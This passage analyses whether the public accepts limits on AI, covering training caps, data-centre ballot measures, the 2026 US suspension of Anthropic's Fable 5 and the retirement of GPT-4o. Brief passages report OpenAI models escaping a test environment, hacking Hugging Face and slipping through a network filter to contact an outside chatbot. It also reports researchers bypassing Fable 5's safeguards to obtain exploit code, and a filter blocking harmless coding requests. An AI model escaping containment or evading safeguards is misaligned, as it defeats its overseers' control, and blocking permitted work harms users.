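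The research on older restrictions mostly supports the first part of this argument. Miami shoppers who could keep buying their usual brand of detergent reacted less to the phosphate ban than those who had to switch, and a chatbot frozen at its current version would be even closer to what people had before. Reactance should also be rare, because most people have never trained a large model. In the first speed-limit experiment, students who seldom drove neither resented the new limit nor talked themselves into liking it. By the same reasoning, a training limit might not become more popular after it takes effect, the way smoking bans did, since people would have no loss to come to terms with.

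If a person can keep her chatbot, it is less clear why depending on it would make her oppose a limit on training new ones. One possible reason, following Barnett's point about investment, is that a limit could hurt people whose pensions or jobs rely on the growth of AI companies, and keeping an old chatbot would not prevent those losses. Another is that if more people want to use AI each year while a government limits chips, prices could rise even though nobody has banned anything they use.

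People may also doubt that they will be allowed to keep the AI they already use. Suppose a woman values her chatbot at 100 and the full benefit of a training limit at 60, or 30 if China goes on training. If China does go on, and she sees a 20% chance that the limit will end up switching off her chatbot, she expects to gain 30 and lose 20, so she narrowly supports the limit. If she comes to depend on the chatbot and values it at 200, her expected loss rises to 40 and she opposes the limit. These numbers are invented, but they show how dependence could reduce support for a rule that lets everyone keep what they have.

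Her doubt would be reasonable, because Barnett describes two ways the permission could fail. If rival states did not trust the devices that monitor chips, they might, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors check. Or a developer might train a catastrophically dangerous model despite the ban. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it, so governments would then have to watch small users too.

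Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes systems that can substantially help to develop harmful ones, so it could cover existing models. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes AI systems as already automating more of the work of building their successors. If governments judged this help substantial, they would have a reason to restrict models that people already use, which would remove the least burdensome part of the plan.

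### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its most advanced training without withdrawing anything from its customers. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a two-week pause in parts of its training after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Work on customer-facing products continued, but the largest planned runs of one kind of training stayed on hold.

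The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, found a gap in the network filter around its training environment and contacted a public chatbot outside. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models and no longer let them use tools. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), reports that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies kept running. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

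The public did not know about the suspension for its first five days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, dates the decision to 25 September, but that was the day OpenAI announced it. The suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun on the day of the incident.

No pollster appears to have asked people about the pause. The most prominent reaction in Condon's story came from President Trump, who said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Lawmakers and technology experts had been pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI did not give a figure, and it has an interest in showing that caution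 puts a company acting alone at a disadvantage.

The pause is weak evidence that people don't object to a limit they can't feel, because it lasted only 11 days and the company imposed it on itself. A government ban lasting years would also have drawbacks that don't appear in so short a pause. The Beijing newspaper reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after incidents with its own models. Because of this, its customers may get some new features later than they otherwise would, but they can't know which ones.

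### Cheaper training

A cap on computing power weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. If governments set the cap at a hundredth of what a dangerous model would need today, developers could train that model under the cap after a little over four years at the slower rate, or a little over one year at the faster rate.

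Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but each reduction would affect more people. A very high cap restricts only a few of the largest companies, whereas a lower one might restrict start-ups and universities. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks the whole approach would probably become unworkable. A government that still tried to enforce the cap would have to police ordinary people's computers. The cap was easy to accept at first because people lost nothing personally, but it would then take away things they own.

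Barnett would slow this down by restricting research into better training methods, a step he thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need. This would affect a small group of researchers who have a good alternative, since they could move to a country that won't cooperate. Losing them would matter far more than losing the same number of chatbot users, because they would take with them the skills the rule is meant to contain.

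The public could also overlook a limit that keeps prices higher than they would otherwise be. Suppose the price of a given level of AI performance were falling 13-fold a year. If a chip shortage doubled the cost of computing and nothing else changed, the price would still fall 6.5-fold that year. Users would see AI getting cheaper and would have to guess how much cheaper it might have been without the limit. The effect on prices could be larger, though, because part of the fall would come from new models and better methods, which a strict regime would also slow.

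### China's own chips

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that China's drive for technological self-sufficiency picked up afterwards. He quotes Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who says the controls have kept Chinese companies off the cutting edge but that they now have their own chips and software. Barnett adds that smuggling is another way around chip limits and leaves no records for governments to trace.

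Chinese users may hardly have noticed the difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so people there were already using local ones. The controls may therefore have hurt Chinese companies considerably while leaving the public with a chatbot about as good as Americans had a few months earlier. China might have developed its own chips anyway for industrial reasons, and Gordon's account doesn't show how much of that development was due to the controls.

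Americans can also switch to Chinese models. In one week of June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many companies, were Chinese. Anthropic revealed that same week that a US government order had restricted access to two of its models, but the order can't explain much of the Chinese lead because, according to Gordon, demand for Chinese models on OpenRouter had already overtaken demand for American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens (small chunks of text) of output, compared with $50 for Anthropic's more capable Fable 5. If the US capped training only at home, American users could turn to Chinese models that kept improving. They would lose less, but the cap would also do less to reduce the danger. The people most likely to turn against it would be those who had supported it for safety reasons.

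Whether people would turn against a training cap depends on whether they heard it was failing. Few people follow chip shipments, but a Chinese model that clearly beat every American one would be front-page news. In the experiments on policies that don't work, evidence of failure cut support from about 50% to 44%. A training cap that hardly anyone had thought about for years could lose that much support in a week.

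### Limits on capability

A government or group of companies could avoid the problem of cheaper training by limiting how capable a model can be, however much computing power is used to train it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits of this kind for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

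On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to companies that broke it.

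Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's results on perplexity and offered to work on shared ones, but he also described the measure's drawbacks as a basis for limits. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore keep within a limit on perplexity and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

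Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles, which include outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

These proposals would limit future models and leave today's products alone, which should make them easy for the public to accept. The public should find it hard to judge them, though, because a voter who has never heard of perplexity can't tell whether a limit is strict or whether a company has evaded it. Such voters must trust whoever does the checking, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't assign that role to anyone. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, likely voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by about three to one, which suggests that many would not want to leave the checking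 to the companies.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters have decided directly on only one kind of compute limit, and they usually voted for it. In the Annenberg survey, taken in February and March 2026, 49% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area, 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. Strong opponents made up 31% of all respondents. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed.

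On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of these contests. They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13, they presumably rejected proposals that would have helped data centres. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), described all 41 measures as restrictions, which is inconsistent with Bonatesta's count.

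The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required a review of certain developments, including data centres. The result does not necessarily mean that they wanted data centres, although Political Wire quotes a Bloomberg headline saying that one town "voted in favor of data centers". Voters may have thought the rule too weak, or objected to its effect on other kinds of building.

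Forty out of 41 overstates how the whole country would vote, because measures usually reach the ballot where data centres are already controversial. But these were binding or official votes by people who would live with the result, so they are better evidence than a survey about a hypothetical law.

Local votes against data centres are poorer evidence about attitudes to limits on AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental groups had been fighting for years. A resident could hold all these objections and still want AI to develop as fast as possible. In the Annenberg survey, only 14% thought AI would have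 a good effect on household utility costs.

### Building it somewhere else

Monterey Park banned data centres in June. A town that refuses a data centre gives up some tax revenue and jobs but avoids the noise and water use, and its residents can still use the same AI products. This continued access should make it easier for towns to refuse.

The benefit of refusing a data centre depends on why residents object to it. If it is built in the next county instead, the town avoids the noise and fumes. The move may do little for electricity bills if both places draw on the same power grid, and it does nothing for residents who voted no in order to slow AI down, because the data centre still gets built. A country that limits training while its rivals continue has the same problem.

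No one appears to have tested whether a company's option to build elsewhere affects votes on data centres. Researchers could ask residents about the same proposed data centre, telling some that the company will build it in another state if the proposal fails, and others that the company will cancel it. If opposition were lower in the second group, the alternative site would be making refusal easier. Opposition might instead be higher in that group, because people who fear AI would gain more from stopping the project altogether.

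Each refusal also gives the next one more weight, because it leaves companies with fewer good alternative sites when they negotiate with a town. After 40 votes in one day, a town that would accept a data centre on the right terms, such as the company paying for its own power supply, may be able to get them, but a town with a full ban has given up the chance to ask. If most places chose a ban, companies would have to build abroad or do without. Chatbot users could then face higher prices or slower service, which no town's ballot had asked voters to consider.

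## Limits on who may use the strongest models

A cap on training or a ban on data centres leaves today's models running. In June 2026 the US government instead cut off access to two models that people had just begun to use, and did not restrict training. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it is the clearest case so far of a model-access limit.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to all customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems.

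Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter saying that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and kept its other models running. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who ran a script to record when his access ended, lost Fable 5 at 9:59 pm.

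The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, later reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
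|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

News reports give different lengths for the episode. Bove (2026) rounds it down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives 18 days, the time the controls were in force. Customers were without Fable 5 for about a day longer than that.

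Part of the dispute was about how the government had acted. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes a secret letter that came without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper about countries that depend on American AI, notes that using American software remotely from abroad had not generally counted as an export. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

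Anthropic's response shows why it helps to separate the different meanings of acceptance. It complied with the order within hours and said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it argued that this order was not a proper use of that power, because the process was neither transparent nor based on technical facts.

### What Fable 5's users did

Fable 5's users could still use Opus 4.8, the best Anthropic model still available, in the same app. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software problems, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%.

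Hua (2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped with a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Hua found 297 developers on GitHub whose pull requests listed Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Of the first group's pull requests that recorded a model, 82.3% listed Fable 5 in those three days. During the suspension, 0.9% listed Fable 5 and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8.

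The developers' output hardly changed. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted into a project within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of −1.4 to +4.3. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it returned.

This measure can understate what they lost. Even before Fable 5 existed, more than nine in ten of their pull requests were accepted within a week, and in a sample of 2,019, authors accepted their own changes 95% of the time. Acceptance therefore mostly means that the developer was satisfied. It doesn't capture extra hours spent or hard problems put off until Fable 5 came back. Hua suspects that developers mainly give AI tools work that older models can already do. If so, Opus 4.8 was a close substitute for most of their tasks but a worse one for the hardest.

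Hua also could not see which developers had switched to a rival, because the labels name only Anthropic's models. The share of these developers' pull requests with a Claude label fell from 16.5% in the three days after the release to 6.7% during the suspension. But it had also been 6.7% before the release, so the fall looks like initial enthusiasm fading rather than developers leaving Claude.

Many of them did not go straight back to Fable 5. In the two weeks after its return, it appeared in only 26.9% of their labelled pull requests. A third of the labels in that period named no model, mostly because of one developer's custom wording. Excluding those labels, the share was about 41%, still half what it had been. Some users may have learned that Opus 4.8 was good enough. But Fable 5 had also become less attractive, because subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it until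 7 July and then had to pay for extra credits, and because a new filter blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic had switched the models off everywhere, so nobody could get around the order with a VPN, as some Italians seem to have done when their country blocked ChatGPT. If the company had been able to check nationality and keep the models on for Americans, a programmer in Berlin could have borrowed an American colleague's account. Because it could not, Americans also lost access, which closed that workaround.

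### Did users leave for a Chinese model?

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) argues that many did, based on daily figures from OpenRouter. Anthropic's share of traffic there fell from 20.7% in the week of 9 June to 17.6% in the week of 23 June. Over the same two weeks, the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rose from 0 to 6.7%. The post concludes that most of the share Anthropic lost went to GLM.

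The fall looks less dramatic in the post's daily figures. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before it released Fable 5, so about half of the fall only reversed the gain from the launch. Total traffic also grew, from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion, and Anthropic's own traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June.

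An older GLM model, GLM-5.1, was also already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total. The 6.7% matches the traffic of the new GLM-5.2 alone, which started from zero, as any new model does. Counting both models, Z.ai's share rose from just under 2% to about 7%, which is still a large gain in two weeks.

The timing suggests that the new model mattered more than the order. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on a Friday night. Over the next three days, GLM traffic was below its usual level, at 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, reached 600 billion the next day and then settled at about 330 billion. People who missed Fable 5 may still have been keener to try the new model.

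GLM-5.2 had other attractions. It is an open-weight model and, according to the post, costs a tenth as much as Fable 5. The newsletter item *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai) reports that it came second only to Opus 4.8 on three long coding tests. Anyone who just wanted the best replacement for Fable 5 could have used Opus 4.8, so those who chose GLM-5.2 probably cared about its price or openness, or distrusted Anthropic.

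Price alone may not explain much of how heavily a model is used. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the study compared different models, and expensive ones tend to be better, which would hide some of the effect of price.

Open models were also gaining share before the order. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), from the maker of a coding tool, puts their share of OpenRouter traffic at 40% in March and 60% in mid-June, a gain of about three points every two weeks. In the blog post's figures, the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fell by 2.9 points in the two weeks after the launch of Fable 5, about as fast as proprietary models had been losing share all spring. The order may have affected which American company lost share,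 since OpenAI's rose slightly, but it doesn't seem to have sped up the shift to open models.

OpenRouter's data is an imperfect measure of the market. Its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that the figures leave out traffic that goes directly to a model's developer, and that token counts don't measure users or spending. Some models also use more tokens for the same job. The blog post gives about 42,000 tokens for GLM-5.2 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5, so a programmer who switched from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would more than double her token count while doing the same work.

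Vendors rank differently by revenue than by tokens. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that in late May, Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter from about 11% of the tokens. The blog post gives Anthropic a much higher token share for early June, 19.1%. Its token shares are probably too high, because its eight vendors account for almost all traffic in the first two weeks it covers, although OpenRouter also sells models from many others.

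Switching also takes effort, even when a good alternative exists. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in a month. The rest used one, so any that had moved to Fable 5 had to set up a replacement.

### Anger online

The blog post also followed discussion on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It reports that anger at the government peaked on 12 June and then faded. Distrust of Anthropic began to grow on 14 June and had overtaken anger at the government by 2 July. The post does not explain how its author measured sentiment, so the order of events is more believable than the exact dates.

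Opus 4.8 was available throughout, so having a substitute did not prevent the first burst of anger. Reactance may be one reason, because the order looked reversible after Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible. The anger may have faded because Opus 4.8 met people's needs or because they moved on to other arguments. We can't tell which without a comparison forum of users who lost a model and had no replacement.

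Some of the hostility to Anthropic was unrelated to alternatives. Commenters mocked the company for spending years warning that AI was dangerous and then complaining when the government believed it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun publicly made the same joke.

The later complaints were about how Anthropic restored Fable 5. Requests that the new filter blocked went to Opus 4.8 instead, and users on Hacker News called the return a "bait and switch". Opus 4.8 had been the best model still available during the suspension, but getting it felt like a loss once Fable 5 was back and people were paying for it. A permitted substitute can thus seem generous or insulting depending on what people think they are entitled to.

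### Foreign governments and users

The order was aimed only at foreigners, but Anthropic's decision caused Americans the same loss. In *The AI cold war*, a European blogger who writes as artificialcode took this as a warning that American models can be "taken away from us overnight by political decision" and recommended building on open-weight models. European politicians called for home-grown models. Most people outside the United States have no vote or representative there, so it is natural that they talked about switching to alternatives, which Hirschman called exit.

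A European model would provide little bargaining power until it exists. An open-weight model is available now, and no government can withdraw copies people have already downloaded, but Europeans would rely on Chinese developers for the next version.

Cyber defenders had the worst alternatives. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, and Fable 5's safeguards block much of that work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had hurt the cyber capabilities of America's allies. On 26 June, a Commerce Department letter restored Mythos 5 only to listed organizations. Anthropic describes these organizations as American, and on 30 June it was still negotiating access for its international partners.

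The European Union's cybersecurity agency also had to wait for Mythos. It would have had to wait even without the order, because Anthropic had chosen to release the model to only a few partners, but the order changed who decided which organizations got access. An agency turned down by a company can offer to pay more or meet extra security conditions, while one shut out by a foreign government must go through diplomats.

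Restoring access to some users first may have created a new grievance, like that of the Indian drivers who were not exempt from the number-plate scheme. A security team in Paris that saw American companies regain access to Mythos 5 would have similar grounds for complaint, although nobody appears to have surveyed such a team.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same limit. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked the company to release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman publicly objected to the government "picking winners and losers", according to the blog post on OpenRouter traffic.

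Customers who were not vetted kept GPT-5.5 and lost nothing they had used before. By the same reasoning as for a training cap, they should have minded less than Fable 5's users did, though no one seems to have polled either group. Altman's complaint was about fairness between customers, which a good substitute would not fix. A bank may manage well with GPT-5.5 and still resent a competitor that has GPT-5.6.

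The limit did not last, and by mid-September a version of GPT-5.6 was the most-used model on OpenRouter. But *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other leading developers had accepted government approval of who could use their most advanced systems, and notes that an executive order in June set up a standing process for reviewing such models before release. If limited releases become routine, customers may come to expect them, as they expect a new medicine to need approval.

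### What the American public thought

Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while both models were still off. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Its later summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), gives 80%, probably because of rounding. Support was 83% among Democrats and 80% among Republicans.

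Respondents could only support or oppose the power, and the lack of a neutral option makes support look higher. The question also assumed that someone had found a risk, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there was a serious one. A person could therefore support the power and still think the government had misused it, which was roughly Anthropic's position.

When the pollsters asked whom people trusted more to judge whether the model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. When asked who should have the final say in disputes of this kind more generally, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Party loyalty seems to have influenced the answers about Anthropic. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 38%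 of Republicans trusted the government more and 9% trusted the company more.

Most respondents had lost nothing, since only 9% of those who had heard of any AI tool had used Claude in the past month, and only some of those users could have tried Fable 5 in its three days on sale. The high support is therefore weak evidence of how people react when a limit takes away something they use. Good substitutes can't explain the support either, because people who lost nothing don't need a substitute.

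The answers by age weakly suggest that heavier use of AI does not make people side with the companies. Adults under 30 were the least likely to have gone a month without using an AI tool, yet 58% of them wanted the government to have the final say, a larger share than in any other age group.

### Open-weight models as a way out

Some people had been preparing for this kind of disruption for years. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own computers. They closely analysed 134 of the most discussed threads on relevant topics, drawn from more than 52,000 posts written between March 2023 and January 2025.

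Members gave several reasons for running their own models. One complained that a company had changed its model without notice and broken his work. Another needed to keep therapy patients' information private. Many found safety filters "paternalistic" and wanted to decide for themselves what a model should refuse. These complaints were about companies, and most concerned limits much smaller than the June order. Open-weight models give these users a way to leave the provider as well as a substitute for its product.

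They also had doubts about regulation that bear on any access limit. Some thought companies published their models partly to make later laws unworkable, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once anyone can have the files. Others expected a ban to push people to download models from untrustworthy sources. They did not think open models added much to the danger, because criminals would find other tools. Lee and colleagues found them mostly unworried about misuse, so they had little reason to value the benefit of a rule.

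The members of one enthusiasts' forum are not typical AI users, and they were writing well before Fable 5. Many still preferred commercial models for some jobs. They complained that open models were difficult to install and generally weaker, and one calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

GLM-5.2 would be even less practical to run at home, because its 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, are far too many for an ordinary computer. Most people who tried it in June probably rented it from a company, as they had rented Fable 5. They were safer from a sudden cut-off only because, if one company or country stopped offering GLM-5.2, another could keep running the same files.

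### Did substitutes soften the anger or discredit the order?

The substitutes clearly reduced the practical loss, at least for programmers. There is much less evidence that they improved anyone's opinion of the order, and they gave its critics their best argument. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried the government, and whether the government had tested them all against the same standard.

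Alternatives can reduce both a user's loss from a limit and the protection it provides, as the simple sum from the worked calculation shows. Suppose a programmer values Fable 5 at 100 and recovers 90 of that with Opus 4.8. She puts a value of 60 on keeping dangerous hacking tools away from attackers. If the order fully achieves this, she scores 60 − 10 = 50 and supports it. If attackers can get nine-tenths of the same help from other models, the benefit to her is only 6, so she scores 6 − 10 = −4 and opposes the order, although her own loss is still only 10.

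In this case, the same model may have had both effects. Opus 4.8 made Fable 5's absence bearable, and it was also one of the models that Anthropic said could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. If Anthropic was right, the order left the danger roughly unchanged. If the government had an undisclosed concern, the order may have done more good than its critics realized, but they could judge it only by what they knew.

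A substitute could not meet the objections to the process either. The members of Congress also wanted to know who had made the decision, on what evidence, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the order. Programmers who never missed Fable 5 could still worry that the next letter would concern a model they relied on. In the flood experiment, fair treatment mattered more than dependence, so a transparent procedure might have improved the order's reputation more than any replacement model would have.

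If Verasight released the individual responses to its survey, researchers could answer part of the question. They could compare support for the blocking power among the roughly 146 respondents who had recently used Claude with support among everyone else. This would show whether people who stood to lose something felt differently, though with so few users the margin of error would be at least eight points. Researchers could also ask Claude users in a new survey about the June order and whether they knew at the time that Opus 4.8 was still available.

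## Withdrawing AI products that people already use

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 after people had used it for only three days, but GPT-4o had been part of ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 without warning in August 2025. Some people had organized their work around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a friend or a partner. OpenAI called GPT-5 its most advanced model, but thousands of users posted protests within hours, as Lai recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

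### Why a better model can be a poor substitute

Suppose a woman values her chatbot at 100 points, 50 for help with her work and 50 for its company in the evenings. Its replacement is a fifth better at her work, which raises that part to 60, but talking to it feels like talking to a stranger, so its company is worth nothing to her. She has lost 40 points in total. The numbers are only illustrative, but a test of a model's abilities would not measure this kind of loss, so it can't settle whether the model is a good substitute.

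In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had not changed, some that it had become much better at understanding them, and others that it could now talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups that read about a change agreed that the new version was more capable. On a 100-point scale, mourning for the old companion averaged 14 with no change, 21 for the better listener and 40 for the companion with 600 lovers. The plain improvement therefore caused little mourning, and users mourned most when the upgrade changed what the relationship meant.

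The same researchers asked 120 users of Replika, a companion app, to imagine losing it or one of several other things. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing a favourite app, but they expected to mourn Replika more. A pet was the only loss they expected to mourn more than Replika. Replika's chief executive helped post the survey in the company's official channels, so the respondents were probably more attached to the app than most users.

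Lai found that among 1,482 posts about GPT-4o from August 2025, about 27% described attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it, for example for work. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that people who thought this way could not imagine moving their companion to another service, so their only response was to protest. But when a companion app called Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Whether users had an alternative therefore depended partly on whether they thought a companion could survive a move.

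Users also called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares GPT generations. The title implies that the newer models are no less empathetic. If they do score as well for empathy, users were reacting to something the scores don't measure, such as familiarity.

### The Keep4o posts

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an optional older model. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

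For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were written in 38 languages. Wu defined the categories and used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort the posts. The model classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to analyse, and 22,879 of those included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Wu counted at most two reasons per post, for a total of 37,269.

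| Reason | Share of all reasons | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 22.55% | 36.73% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 18.79% | 30.60% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 17.95% | 29.25% |
| No equivalent alternative | 17.30% | 28.18% |
| Public value and social ethics | 15.46% | 25.19% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 6.97% | 11.35% |
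| Other | 0.98% | 1.60% |

The 17.30% figure probably understates how much the lack of a substitute mattered. A user who writes that GPT-4o's replies were warmer is also complaining about its replacement, but the post may count only as a comment on style. Similarly, users who miss their relationship with GPT-4o are saying that no other model can provide it.

A better model would not have satisfied everyone, though. About a third of the posts that cited rights or legitimacy gave no other reason, a higher share than in any other main category. Of the 27,560 posts that asked for something specific, 46% asked OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, slightly more than the 42% that asked for access to GPT-4o. Only about 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

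Only 2.32% of the analysed #keep4o posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted GPT-4o could be replaced. But people who liked GPT-5, or who had happily moved to a rival, had little reason to post under the hashtag. The sample therefore leaves out most of the people who found a good substitute, and it can't show what share of ChatGPT's users found one.

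The posts also come from a small group who averaged almost ten each, so a few prolific people may have had a large effect on the percentages. Wu checked the coding of the six main reasons on a sample of 200 posts. One person's judgments agreed with the majority of five language models at between 0.52 and 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for the lack of an equivalent alternative. Wu has not yet checked the coding of the topics or the demands. With coding this rough, the small gap between rights and the lack of an alternative means little.

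### Did the restoration teach users to fight?

Laurin's experiments suggest that people accept a rule they can't change but resist it if they might still overturn it. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days after users protested its removal. If those users concluded that they could make OpenAI reverse its decisions, we would expect them to protest harder the next time.

More people posted under the hashtag around the retirement in February 2026, when activity peaked, than in August. But by then the movement had had six months to grow, and two weeks' notice gave its members a deadline to organize around. Wu reports the demands for all eight months together, so the paper doesn't show whether calls to restore the model became more common after August.

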